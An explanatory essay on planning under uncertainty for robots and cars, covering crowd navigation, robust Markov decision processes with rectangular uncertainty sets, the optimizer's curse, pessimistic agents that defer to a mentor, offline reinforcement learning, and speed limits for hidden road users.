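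A robot that expects people to yield may push its way through a crowd. Trautman saw this danger in one possible design, which first fixes the robot's path and then predicts how the crowd will respond. Such a planner can choose any path and assume that everyone will get out of the way, which Trautman warns would produce an "obnoxious robot" and a potentially dangerous one. The joint model avoids this assumption by treating the robot as one more member of the crowd, which must also adjust its path.

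The joint model still starts by assuming that people will cooperate. Trautman argues that observation corrects this assumption when it is wrong. As the robot approaches someone who isn't moving aside, the evidence outweighs the assumption and the robot goes around them. Relying on this correction is reasonable for a robot that travels at 0.3 m/s and stops within half a second, because it covers at most 15 cm in that time. A car at 50 km/h covers about 7 m in half a second, and its braking distance is much longer than the robot's.

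People must also notice the robot before they can make room for it. The cafeteria team's first version, a low base with a camera and a laptop, was nearly invisible to diners once the density passed 0.3 people per square metre, so the team added a torso, face and hat. The runs therefore measured how people treat a conspicuous, unfamiliar robot with a researcher walking behind it. People may be less willing to make room for delivery robots they see many times a week.

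The interaction term is crude. Vemula, Muelling and Oh (2017) object in *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* that hand-written formulas based on distance capture only simple encounters and fail in complicated crowds. In Trautman's formula, everyone avoids everyone else equally strongly, but a person pushing a wheelchair or carrying hot soup has less freedom to step aside than the formula implies. A measure of net safety would also have to include the effort of people who stepped aside and any harm they came to after the robot had passed, which a count of unsafe runs leaves out.

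Simulation can show how much a planner depends on people's cooperation. *HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang et al., 2026) tested five planners in 500 scenes based on recordings of real pedestrians. In one version the simulated people reacted to the robot, and in the other they followed their recorded paths regardless of the robot. Coming within half a metre of someone counted as a collision.

| Planner | Collisions when people react | Collisions when they do not | Time frozen when they do not |
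|---|---|---|---|
| HiCrowd | 0% | 12% | 0.1% |
| MPC | 0% | 9% | 5.6% |
| ORCA | 0% | 26% | 4.4% |
| CrowdAttn | 0% | 44% | 0.5% |
| SARL | 0% | 71% | 1.4% |

MPC, or model predictive control, repeatedly plans a few steps ahead while assuming that people will keep walking at a constant velocity. ORCA is a geometric rule that has each traveller do part of the work of avoiding a collision. SARL and CrowdAttn learned to navigate by trial and error in simulation. None of the five hit anyone as long as people reacted, but this is partly because the simulated people followed the ORCA rule and avoided collisions much more reliably than real people do. When the simulated people stopped reacting, most of SARL's attempts ended in a collision, a weakness that a test with only cooperative pedestrians would have missed.

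Freezing did make the robot somewhat safer in these scenes. MPC froze most often and ran out of time in 15% of them, but it had the fewest collisions. It lost this advantage in a denser artificial crowd of two opposing streams, where it again froze more than HiCrowd but collided in 9% of scenes, compared with HiCrowd's 1%. Simulated people who ignore the robot will walk into it even when it is standing still, so this kind of simulation makes stopping look more dangerous than it would be among people who can see the robot.

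### Moving without pushing

Zhu and colleagues designed the planner HiCrowd to keep a robot moving without requiring anyone to yield. It groups nearby people by position, speed and direction, and a learned policy picks a target point that lets the robot join a group heading roughly its way. Model predictive control then steers the robot towards that point while keeping clear of individuals. HiCrowd forecasts each person's movement independently, as did the planners Trautman criticised, but a robot moving with a group rarely needs people to make way for it.

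In one scene, the robot's goal lies beyond a crowd coming the other way. MPC and ORCA drove into the oncoming stream and froze. CrowdAttn did the same and forced groups of people to split up around it. HiCrowd took a detour alongside people going in its direction and arrived first. Zhu and colleagues show this disturbance to pedestrians only in individual examples and did not measure how far people had to move aside. Their closest measure is the average minimum distance between the robot and a pedestrian, which for HiCrowd was at least 1.35 m in every test.

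Another approach is to reduce the penalty for being close to people when closeness is unavoidable. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, trained a simulated robot to cross a 3 m by 3 m space with 11 to 16 people in it, and tested it with up to 21. They penalised the robot during training for entering anyone's personal space, but scaled the penalty down as the crowd grew denser. Otherwise the penalty, summed over all the neighbours, would grow with the crowd until avoiding people mattered more than making progress.

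In trials with 21 people, the new planner reached its goal without a collision 86.4% of the time when its personal-space penalty was scaled to stop it growing with the number of people. The rate was 80.4% without the scaling and 79.6% without the penalty. This suggests that the penalty helps only when it is scaled, but the evidence is weak because the unscaled result varied by about seven percentage points between repeats. ORCA achieved 74.8% even though it was given everyone's exact position and velocity, and it froze more as the crowd grew. The new planner was stationary less than 1% of the time. It reached its goal in more than 98% of trials, but in over a tenth of all trials it hit someone on the way.

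Keeping a robot from freezing can be a mistake if its planner can't find a better option. *EvoPlan* (2026) describes a robot carrying out missions in a simulated factory with up to 50 people walking around. With ten people, it kept about a metre away from everyone and hit nobody. When the factory became busier and every route passed through someone's personal space, the robot gave up that clearance to keep making progress. With 50 people, it averaged about 2.5 collisions per run. The factory then had only one person per 24 square metres, far less crowded than the cafeteria at lunchtime, but people bunched together and the robot could not find a way around them in time. Stopping until they had passed would have been slower and probably safer.

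Trials in real crowds since the cafeteria study have provided less evidence. Zhu and colleagues ran HiCrowd 20 times across a busy science museum during a holiday, often with about ten people nearby, and saw no collisions or freezing. Their ethics committee required a touch sensor on the robot's handle, so the robot moved only while a supervisor held on. Visitors may well have been making room for the supervisor.

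## When does planning for the worst-case model choose the worse action?

Trautman's cooperative planner depended on the accuracy of its model of how people make room. Enlarging the uncertainty set protects against a mistaken model, but it can also make the planner choose an action that is more dangerous than an alternative under every model that could be true. This happens when the set includes combinations of bad outcomes that cannot occur together, and the standard simplification for making the calculation manageable adds such combinations.

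### The robust Markov decision process

An ordinary Markov decision process assumes that its transition probabilities are known. In practice, engineers estimate them from limited data, and a planner searching for the best action tends to pick one that the estimates make look better than it is. Ou and Bi (2024) point out in their review, *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, that such an error does more damage in a sequence of decisions than in a single one, because it persists at every step.

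A robust MDP replaces the single estimate with an uncertainty set. The planner looks for the policy (a rule giving an action for every state) that does best under the worst member of the set. Researchers had worked on versions of this since the 1970s. Ou and Bi credit the modern form to Iyengar (2005) and to Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), who arrived at it independently. Its central equation is

*v*(*s*) = max over *a* of { min over *p* in *U*(*s*, *a*) of Σ *p*(*s*′) × [*r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γ* × *v*(*s*′)] },

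where the sum runs over every state *s*′ that may follow.

Here *s* is the current state, *a* is an action, and *s*′ is the next state. The reward for the step is *r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), and *v*(*s*′) is the worst-case value of continuing from *s*′. The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. *U*(*s*, *a*) contains every list of transition probabilities *p* that the designers consider possible for that state and action. For each action, the planner finds the list that gives the lowest expected total reward, then picks the action whose lowest total is highest.

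If every *U*(*s*, *a*) contains only one list, this is the ordinary Bellman equation, the kind that ACAS X's designers solved to fill their table. A computer can solve the robust version in much the same way, by working backwards from the end. If there is no fixed end, it starts from a guess for *v* and applies the equation repeatedly. If *γ* is 0.9, each pass shrinks the largest error by at least a tenth.

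### Why designers use rectangular sets

The equation treats each state and action separately. This is correct only if the worst case in one state leaves the possibilities in every other state unchanged. Researchers call a set of possible models with this property rectangular. For example, the chance of safely crossing each of two road junctions might lie between 0.95 and 0.99. If every pair of values is possible, the pairs fill a square on a graph. If at most one junction can be bad at a time, the corner where both values are 0.95 is missing, and the set is not rectangular.

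Assuming the set is rectangular greatly reduces the computation. Ten junctions that can each be good or bad have 1,024 combinations, but the computer can find the worst one with ten separate comparisons.

Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proved that equations of this kind give the correct worst case for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the set is rectangular, or becomes so once all mixtures of its members are added. For unrestricted sets, *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that even approximating the worst case of a given policy is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

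Rectangular sets come in two versions, and the stricter one can lead a planner to do nothing. Suppose a landslide has blocked one of two roads, and an ambulance at the fork doesn't know which. If the set is rectangular for each state and action, the planner assumes the worst case for each road separately. Both roads then look blocked, so the planner has no reason to send the ambulance. If the set is rectangular only for each state, it can preserve the fact that one road is open, and the planner can toss a coin for an even chance of choosing that road. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) use an example with the same structure to show that the best robust policy may have to be random. However, neither version can express a link between different states.

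### Ten junctions and a detour

An example with invented numbers shows how that limitation can affect a decision. A car can take a route with ten junctions, and it normally crosses each one safely with probability 0.99. If a junction's traffic lights are out for repair, that probability falls to 0.95. The city never repairs more than two sets of lights at once. The car can instead take a detour, which is safe with probability 0.75.

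The robust planner works backwards. From the last junction, the worst-case chance of arriving safely is 0.95. From the one before, it is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. At the third junction from the end, the planner again assumes that the lights are out. That makes three failures, which the city's limit rules out, but the equation has no term for the number of failures already assumed. By the start of the route, the worst-case chance has fallen to 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the planner takes the detour.

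| Junctions with lights out | Can it happen? | Route is safe | Detour is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 0.904 | 0.75 |
| 1 | Yes | 0.868 | 0.75 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.833 | 0.75 |
| 5 | No | 0.736 | 0.75 |
| 10 | No | 0.599 | 0.75 |

In the true worst case, two sets of lights are out and the chance of completing the route without a crash is 0.95² × 0.99⁸, or about 0.83. The detour is therefore less safe under every possible model. In 1,000 trips, it leads to 250 crashes, compared with 167 on the route in the worst case and 96 when all the lights work. The detour would be safer only if at least five sets failed together.

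Planning for the worst case can be a reasonable trade. If the detour were safe with probability 0.88, it would be slightly worse than the route on a normal day but clearly better when two sets of lights were out. The rectangular planner makes a mistake only when the detour's probability of being safe lies between the false worst case of 0.60 and the true one of 0.83. That gap widens on longer journeys because the planner adds an imaginary failure at every extra junction. With 20 junctions, the false worst case is 0.36 and the true one is 0.75.

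The example also assumes that the limit of two holds. If a power cut can put out all the lights in the district, 0.60 is a real possibility, and a planner that relied on the limit would be too confident.

### Limiting how much can go wrong at once

The most direct remedy is to write the limit into the model. Mannor, Mebel and Xu's method, named after the saying that lightning does not strike twice, starts from the normal probabilities and allows only a fixed number of departures from them on any one journey.

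In the junction example, let *v*(*j*, *k*) be the worst-case chance of getting safely from junction *j* to the end if *k* sets of lights were out earlier on the route. While *k* is 0 or 1,

*v*(*j*, *k*) = the smaller of 0.99 × *v*(*j* + 1, *k*) and 0.95 × *v*(*j* + 1, *k* + 1).

Once *k* reaches 2, only the term 0.99 × *v*(*j* + 1, 2) remains. The computer now has to handle up to three versions of each junction. It gets the correct figure of 0.83, and the planner keeps to the route.

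Grand-Clément stresses that the planner must be able to observe how many departures have already occurred, which real vehicles may not be able to do. This doesn't matter if the car commits to its route at the start, but if it can turn off halfway, the best decision depends on how many sets of lights have been out so far. The car can see that a traffic light is dark, but many other changes in probability are not visible. After one safe crossing, for example, the car can barely tell whether the chance of crossing safely was 0.99 or 0.95.

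Another way to limit the total is to cap the combined size of all the departures. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) studies sets shaped like a ball around the best estimate, so a large error in one state leaves less room for errors elsewhere. The smallest rectangular set containing this ball is a box. When a box has many dimensions, most of it lies in its corners, where errors are large in many states at once. In ten dimensions, the ball fills only about 0.25% of the box.

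Kumar and colleagues show that the general hardness result does not apply to these sets, and they give the first algorithms for finding a policy's worst case over them. They treat the ball as a collection of infinitely many rectangular sets, each of which divides the total error between states differently. The planner still has to search for the best policy. Other recent work accepts a weaker guarantee in return for a more realistic set. For instance, *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) allows sets that are not rectangular, but gives a looser limit on how far the result may fall short of the best policy.

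A ball is also a different assumption from the city's limit. If it is just large enough to allow two junctions at 0.95, it also allows all ten to be slightly worse than normal, at about 0.972 each. The route's worst case is then 0.754, barely better than the detour, so a planner using this set would make the right choice by luck.

### Shared causes

Transition probabilities in different states often rise and fall together because they share a cause, such as rain. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clement, 2018) represents this with a factor model. Each factor is an uncertain probability distribution over the next state, and the transition probabilities for each state and action are a fixed mixture of the factors. In two numerical examples, the robust policy from this model did better than one based on a state-rectangular uncertainty set, both in the worst case and under the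 best estimate of the probabilities.

Grand-Clément and colleagues later weakened the case for this remedy. They showed that calculations with factor models are manageable only if the reward does not depend on the next state, and that under this condition the model gives the same worst case as the smallest rectangular set containing it. The worst version of a factor puts the most weight on bad next states, and this version is the same wherever the factor is used, so letting the worst case vary from state to state makes nothing worse. The gains in the 2018 experiments therefore came from comparing two differently built sets, not from the links between states. A factor model would not help the junction planner either, because if it allowed each set of lights to fail, its worst case would again be 0.60 or lower.

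### Smaller sets from data

Designers can also keep the set rectangular and make it smaller. They usually build it from data, as a region that contains the true probabilities with, say, 95% confidence. In *Beyond Confidence Regions*, Russel and Petrik call the solutions from the standard formula for the region's size "hopelessly conservative". For a model with ten states and two actions, and 100 observations of each action in each state, the formula gives a set that allows up to about a quarter of the probability to shift to the worst outcome. Reducing this to a twentieth takes about 2,500 observations of each action in each state.

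Russel and Petrik argue that a 95% region is larger than a 95% guarantee requires. The region has to allow for errors in every direction, but a guarantee about a policy's return depends only on errors that lower the return. Their algorithm identifies those errors and uses them to build a smaller set. It needs a prior belief about the probabilities, and if it hasn't finished after 100 rounds, it falls back on an ordinary region. Reaching a stated return with 95% probability is related to chance constraints, which limit the probability of failure.

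A smaller set would help the junction planner only if the range from 0.95 to 0.99 reflected a lack of data. The planner would choose the route once the lower end rose above 0.972. But if crossings are that dangerous when the lights are out, more data will confirm 0.95, and the planner will keep taking the detour.

Knowing that probabilities share causes can shrink a set much further. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker's *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* describes a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. The chance of successful communication differs from place to place but always depends on the same two reliabilities. The standard method estimates a range for this chance separately at each place. The paper's method instead uses all the observations together to narrow down the two reliabilities, then calculates the range for each place from them.

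Both methods were tested on the same policy and the same 100,000 simulated runs, at 99.9% confidence. In the smallest version of the rover task, the standard method guaranteed only that the policy's chance of success was at least 0. The new method guaranteed that it was between 0.488 and 0.515. A planner relying on the standard guarantee would therefore choose a policy with a guaranteed success rate of 0.1 over this one, which works about half the time. In a task about avoiding another aircraft, the new method raised the guarantee from 0.67 to 0.725, but the calculation took 47 seconds instead of 4.

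The fully linked problem is still NP-hard, so Schnitzer and colleagues solve a rectangular approximation that is smaller than the usual one. They must also assume they know how the probabilities depend on the shared causes. Data that contradict this assumption can rule out every possible value, which provides a partial check. If the assumption is correct, the chance of this is at most 0.1%.

### How much to pay for a better worst case

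Even with a well-chosen set, a policy that does best in the worst case usually does less well on the best estimate. Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2006), calculate the whole range of compromises. If *P* is a policy's expected reward on the best estimate and *R* its reward in the worst case, they find the policy that maximises

*λ* × *P* + (1 − *λ*) × *R*

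for every weight *λ* from 0 to 1. Designers can then see what each improvement in the worst case costs before they choose.

In the experiment, a machine costs more to run as it wears out. At each stage, the operator either replaces it at a known price or keeps running it at a cost known only to lie within a range.

| Policy | Total cost on the best estimate | Total cost in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
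| Best on the best estimate (*λ* = 1) | 16.79 | 29.28 |
| Best in the worst case (*λ* = 0) | 18.76 | 25.68 |

The robust policy costs about 12% more under the best estimate and about 12% less in the worst case. If these were the only two possibilities, the robust policy would be cheaper on average only if the worst case had a probability above about 35%. The worst case is rectangular, since it sets every running cost to the top of its range at once.

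Xu and Mannor also simulated each policy 300 times with costs drawn uniformly from the ranges. Policies close to the best estimate had the lowest average cost, but more robust ones did better when the score penalised expensive runs heavily. The method is efficient only if the rewards alone are uncertain. When transition probabilities are uncertain too, the best compromise can depend on how the system reached its current state, which may make it impractical to calculate.

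### Comparing with what the system does now

A worst-case value says little about whether a new policy would be an improvement. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, therefore compare each policy with a baseline, normally the one already in use. If *ρ*(*π*, *P*) is the return of policy *π* under model *P*, and *π*_B is the baseline, they choose the policy that maximises

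min over *P* in the set of { *ρ*(*π*, *P*) − *ρ*(*π*_B, *P*) }.

The usual test compares the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case. These may come from different models, even though both policies face the same one. Petrik and colleagues point out that the baseline can fail this test even when compared with itself. The junction route would fail it, because its worst case in the rectangular set is 0.60 and its best case is 0.90.

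If the car already uses the route, the regret method keeps it there even with the faulty rectangular set, because the detour is worse by 0.15 in the model where all the lights work. But if the car already uses the detour, the method keeps it there too, because the route is worse by 0.15 in the impossible model with ten failures. The regret method therefore stops the false worst case from causing a bad change, but it can also keep a bad choice in place. If the set included the limit of two failures, the method would switch the car from the detour to the route, for a guaranteed gain of 0.08.

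Petrik and colleagues prove that their problem is NP-hard even for rectangular sets, although it becomes tractable if the baseline's effects are known exactly. The best policy may also need to choose actions at random. In one of their examples with two models, each of two actions improves on the baseline under a different model and equals it under the other, so only choosing randomly between them guarantees an expected gain under both. They call a policy safe if its return is at least as high as the baseline's, so a "safe" policy may still cause accidents that the reward doesn't count.

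### Three different complaints

Critics often call worst-case planning too conservative, which can mean several things. The mildest complaint is that it lowers the average reward, as it did in the machine experiment. This is expected, because no policy can earn a higher average reward under the best-estimate model than the policy that is optimal for that model. A lower average reward may still be worth accepting to avoid disasters.

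A more serious complaint is that worst-case planning reduces safety because the reward omits some harms, such as harm to the motorcyclist behind a braking car. Enlarging the uncertainty set cannot correct this, because every model in the set omits the same harms. Experiments by Xu and Mannor and by Schnitzer and colleagues could not detect this effect because they score each policy on the quantity it is meant to optimise. The closest evidence is a simulation by Tolksdorf and colleagues in which leaving out one party's risk raised the total risk, but their planner was not a robust MDP.

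The remaining complaint is that impossible models make the planner choose a more dangerous action, as in the junction example. Theory shows that this can happen. Rectangular sets often contain impossible models, and these weaken the guarantees, as the rover's guarantee of 0 shows. There is much less evidence that they cause more accidents. The closest is a simulation by Schnitzer and colleagues that measures how often an aircraft reaches its goal without crashing under policies based on different sets. They report that the tighter sets again did better. However, each set also guided its own data collection, so part of the advantage may have come from better data rather than better planning.

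## When do imagined hazards make an agent safer?

The junction planner chose badly because it planned for failures that could not happen together. An agent that plans using its best estimates has the opposite weakness, since it favours options whose dangers it has underestimated. An imagined hazard can correct for this, even if it is probably not real, as long as it steers the agent towards a safe option.

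### Why the best-looking option disappoints

A planner that scores many options and takes the highest score tends to pick one whose score is too high, even if every score is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, all the options are equally good, and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score is then too high by an average of 0.85 with three options and 1.54 with ten.

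*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that also applies when the options' true values differ. The winner is the option with the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, while its true value is no higher than the best option's. The best option's estimate is right on average, so the winner's estimate cannot be too low on average, and it is usually too high.

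Real differences between the options weaken the effect, but less than Smith and Winkler first thought. For three options whose true values are one unit apart, they originally put the average overestimate at 0.22, then corrected it to 0.54 (Smith and Winkler, 2007). Shared errors also weaken the effect. If a car's software misjudges the grip of the road and this raises every manoeuvre's score equally, the error doesn't change which manoeuvre scores highest.

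When all the estimates are equally uncertain, allowing for the curse lowers the planner's expectations but leaves its choice unchanged. The choice can change when some options are harder to judge than others. A reader's comment on the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has an accurate label that reads 50. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but each label is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest reads 60. If the nine boxes are equally full, the highest of their labels is about 12 too high on average. Subtracting 12 from all nine labels lowers the 60 to 48, so the planner chooses the accurately labeled box instead.

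Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, meaning what one would have guessed before the analysis. In the simplest case, the adjusted value is

The adjusted estimate is *α* × estimate + (1 − *α*) × prior expectation, where *α* = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²).

The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, tested this on 30 simulated charity projects. The true effects had a spread of 100 lives. The errors in the estimates had a spread of 50 lives for the well-evidenced half of the projects and 200 for the poorly evidenced half. Choosing the highest estimate meant picking a poorly evidenced project 93% of the time, usually wrongly, and ignoring those projects would have saved nearly twice as many lives. The formula gives well-evidenced estimates a weight of 0.8 and poorly evidenced ones a weight of 0.2. Choosing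 with these weights meant picking a well-evidenced project 90% of the time, and it saved more lives than either simpler rule.

This adjustment produces a better best estimate, so strictly speaking it isn't inflation. It raises scores that fall below the prior expectation, whereas a penalty on uncertainty would lower them further. But it requires knowing how widely the true values and the errors are spread, and titotal points out that both are hard to estimate in practice. A penalty on uncertainty is a rougher substitute that can still improve the choice among high-scoring options.

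### An agent that respects precedent

A penalty of this kind deals with errors in known options. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent meant to also avoid disasters its designers never thought of. The agent is a mathematical ideal that no computer could run in full. It holds a large collection of world-models, each a complete account of how the world responds to actions, and updates their probabilities as it gains experience. At each step, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a setting called *β*. It then finds the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

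An example with invented numbers shows what *β* does. A warehouse robot can take its usual route or a new shortcut, and rewards range from 0 to 1.

| World-model | Probability | Reward for shortcut | Reward for usual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shortcut is fine | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The shortcut ends in disaster | 0.08 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Everything ends in disaster | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

With *β* at 0.85, the robot considers only the top row and takes the shortcut. At 0.95, it also considers the second row, which lowers the shortcut's worst case to 0, so the robot keeps to the usual route. At 0.99, it considers all three rows, and both routes score 0.

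In that last case, the agent hands the decision to a mentor, who may be a human or a trusted program. It also does so, with some randomness, when the mentor might get much more reward than the agent's own worst case. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability that it hands over a decision falls to zero. The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, and the agent learns to favour the one that gives more reward.

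Their safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause any given event that has never happened before, even if nobody can define the event or would recognise it. The proof relies on a hypothetical hazard. One of the agent's models matches the real world exactly until the event happens, after which the reward is zero forever. Since the event has never happened, no observation can make this model less probable relative to the true one. While the agent keeps the model under consideration, any action that causes the event has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

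If *w* is the probability the agent gave this model at the start, the chance that the agent respects the precedent is at least

1 − (1 − *β*) / *w*.

An agent has to be extremely pessimistic to guarantee that it will avoid a hazard it initially thought unlikely. For a hazard with a starting probability of 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires *β* to be 0.99999. The guarantee does not cover the mentor's actions, so a reckless mentor can still cause the disaster.

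Raising *β* makes the agent consider more disasters, which makes it more likely that every action scores 0 and the mentor has to decide. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually stops deferring to the mentor, but cannot say how long this takes. They do not analyse an agent without a mentor, but their formula breaks ties arbitrarily, so if every action scores 0 at *β* = 0.99, a warehouse robot with nobody to ask might take the shortcut. Too much pessimism would then remove the protection the robot had at 0.95. Adding an option to stop would not help, because stopping also scores 0 if everything ends in disaster. Cohen and Hutter also cite 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which extreme worst-case learning did more harm than good.

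### Lava and the pot of gold

An agent can also be wrong about what its designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that will cross dirt and grass. The function assigns scores to different kinds of ground, but Alice doesn't think of lava, so a robot that takes her scores literally may drive into it.

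Their robot instead treats Alice's scores as evidence of what she wants on the map she had in mind. The probability that her true scores are *w* is proportional to

P(*w*) × exp(*k* × *w*·*φ*) / *Z*(*w*).

Here P(*w*) is the probability before seeing her scores, and *k* measures how good a designer she is. *φ* lists how much of each kind of ground the robot would cross on the training map if it followed her scores, and *w*·*φ* is the total true score for that journey. *Z*(*w*) adjusts for how well the robot would have done there with other scores. The training map has no lava, so lava's entry in *φ* is zero and its true score drops out of the calculation. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from Alice's scores, and as far as it knows, lava could be anything from excellent to disastrous.

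The robot draws a sample of possible true scores and chooses the path that does best under the worst of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested it on simulated maps with 5% lava, where it drove into lava much less often than a robot that took the scores literally. It could do this even without a lava detector, using raw sensor readings. When a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, all the methods did much worse.

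Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the same reasoning makes the robot avoid good things it has never seen, such as "a giant pot of gold". Their experiment could not measure this drawback, because lava was the only unfamiliar ground and they counted only how often the robot touched it. Whether to avoid everything unfamiliar depends on how much of it is dangerous. If a detour does 1 unit of harm and lava does 100, detours are worthwhile when more than one unfamiliar patch in a hundred is lava. If some patches hold gold, the proportion of lava has to be higher.

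The robot can take the worst case once for the whole path or separately at each step. Taking it separately resembles the rectangular sets that misled the junction planner, but here it avoided lava more reliably. A whole-path calculation needs a single set of scores in which every dangerous kind of ground scores badly, and the robot's limited sample of possible scores may not contain one. The extra conservatism of taking the worst case at each step made up for this limit in the sample.

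Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because a score means something only in comparison with another. The choice of reference point affects what the robot does when in doubt. If the designers set the starting position's score to zero, a very uncertain robot stays where it is. If they instead use the average ground on the training map as the reference, the robot tries to behave as it would have on that map. This second choice worked best in the tests.

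### Learning from a fixed record

The optimizer's curse is especially troublesome for a system that learns from a fixed record, such as a log of past journeys, because it cannot try a doubtful action to see what happens. Researchers call this offline reinforcement learning. Jin, Yang and Wang proposed a pessimistic method for it in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020). As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the method values each action as

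estimated reward + estimated value of what follows − *Γ*,

where the penalty *Γ* is large for actions that rarely appear in the record.

Suppose a delivery firm's vans have driven route A 10,000 times, 95% of them without incident, and route B four times, all without incident. A pessimistic planner subtracts a penalty of 1/√*n* from the success rate of a route driven *n* times. It scores route A at 0.95 − 0.01 = 0.94 and route B at 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so it takes A. A neutral planner applies no penalty and takes B. Pessimism prevents 15 incidents per 100 trips if B is really safe 80% of the time, but causes 4 if B is safe 99% of the time.

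The main argument for pessimism is that it needs good data on only one good option. If no estimate is off by more than its penalty, the pessimist's choice falls short of the best option by at most twice the best option's penalty, however uncertain the others are. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) extends this to sequences of decisions, where a pessimistic method can do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. The guarantees it gives without pessimism require good coverage of every policy. If the data cover everything, *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reports that estimates without a penalty achieve the best possible worst-case rate of learning.

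*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) challenges the idea that pessimism is the best choice. It studies single decisions between options, some of which have more recorded data than others. It compares planners that subtract a margin for uncertainty from each option's estimated value, ignore uncertainty, or add the margin as a bonus. All three have the same worst-case loss, apart from a slowly growing factor. That loss depends on the option with the least data, which the pessimistic planner misses if it is excellent and the other two may choose even if it is terrible.

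The three planners differ in particular cases. Pessimism does well if the record contains a good option that people have tried often, while optimism does well if they have tried all the bad options often, even if they neglected the good ones. Xiao and colleagues argue that the first situation is more common when there are many options. When there are ten options and a random five are well tested, their formula gives pessimism a better guarantee than optimism in at least 99.6% of cases. With two options, each has the better guarantee about half the time. They also prove that no method comes close to the best possible result in every case.

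*Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) accepts that optimism and pessimism tie in the worst case, but finds that pessimism does better when judged against the policy that produced the record. That comparison matters to a firm that wants to do no worse than its current drivers. If the system can keep learning on the job, optimism can overtake pessimism, because trying uncertain options produces useful data.

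Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, removed the penalties. Their agent considers many possible world-models, maximises its average reward across them and adapts as it learns which kind of world it is in. It was competitive with the leading conservative methods on standard benchmarks and set new records on seven datasets. In a simpler test, this neutral approach did well on poor-quality data where conservatism failed. However, the benchmarks measure reward, not whether the agent and the people nearby would survive the mistakes it learns from in use.

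How designers distribute pessimism can matter more than how much they use. In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) prove that mild pessimism can generalize less well to new situations than extreme pessimism if the mild version treats equivalent situations differently. This can happen with a robot arm whose data cover some directions better than others, although reaching is equally hard in all of them. Nichols and Zeckhauser similarly criticized uneven caution in chemical regulation.

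### What counts as a safe default

Pessimism helps in all these cases because the agent has something better to fall back on, such as a mentor, familiar ground or a well-tested route. The agent must also be most uncertain where its estimates are least reliable. The case for pessimism is strongest when a mistake would be irreversible and missing an opportunity would do little harm. A mentor or new data can also end the caution once it is no longer needed, but without either, the robot will keep avoiding the pot of gold indefinitely.

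A familiar action can still be an unsafe default. A log from an empty test track might contain thousands of hard stops without a single rear impact. A pessimistic learner would give hard braking a tiny penalty because the log has so much data on it. The learner would then treat braking as the safe default even with a motorcyclist close behind, a situation that never appears in the log.

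## How should a car plan for people and vehicles it cannot see?

The obvious safe default for a car passing a parked van is to drive slowly enough to stop for anyone who might step out. Engineers can calculate that speed once they decide who might be hidden and how fast that person could move. The car barely moves if they allow for every possibility, but any possibility they rule out is a risk that someone else bears.

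Hidden road users cause crashes. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes three collisions involving driverless Waymo taxis. In San Francisco, one collided with a car that had been hidden by a city bus, and another struck a cyclist who had been hidden behind a delivery truck. In Phoenix, one collided with a left-turning vehicle that had been hidden by an SUV in the next lane. Waymo reported only minor injuries.

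### From a blind spot to a speed limit

A planner first works out which areas are hidden from the sensors. It then places a hypothetical road user, often called a phantom, at the edge of each area, where someone could reach the car's path soonest. It calculates everywhere the phantom could reach in the next few seconds, which engineers call the reachable set. For a pedestrian, who can turn in any direction, this is a circle that grows at walking or running speed. For a vehicle, it is usually a stretch of lane.

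The car must be able to stop before the point where the phantom would enter its path. Suppose that point is *d* metres ahead and the car is travelling at speed *v*. Its brakes take effect after *t* seconds and then slow it at a rate *a*. It covers *v* × *t* before braking and *v*²/(2*a*) while braking, so it stops in time if

*v* × *t* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*.

Solving for *v* gives the highest permitted speed:

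*v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*) − *at*.

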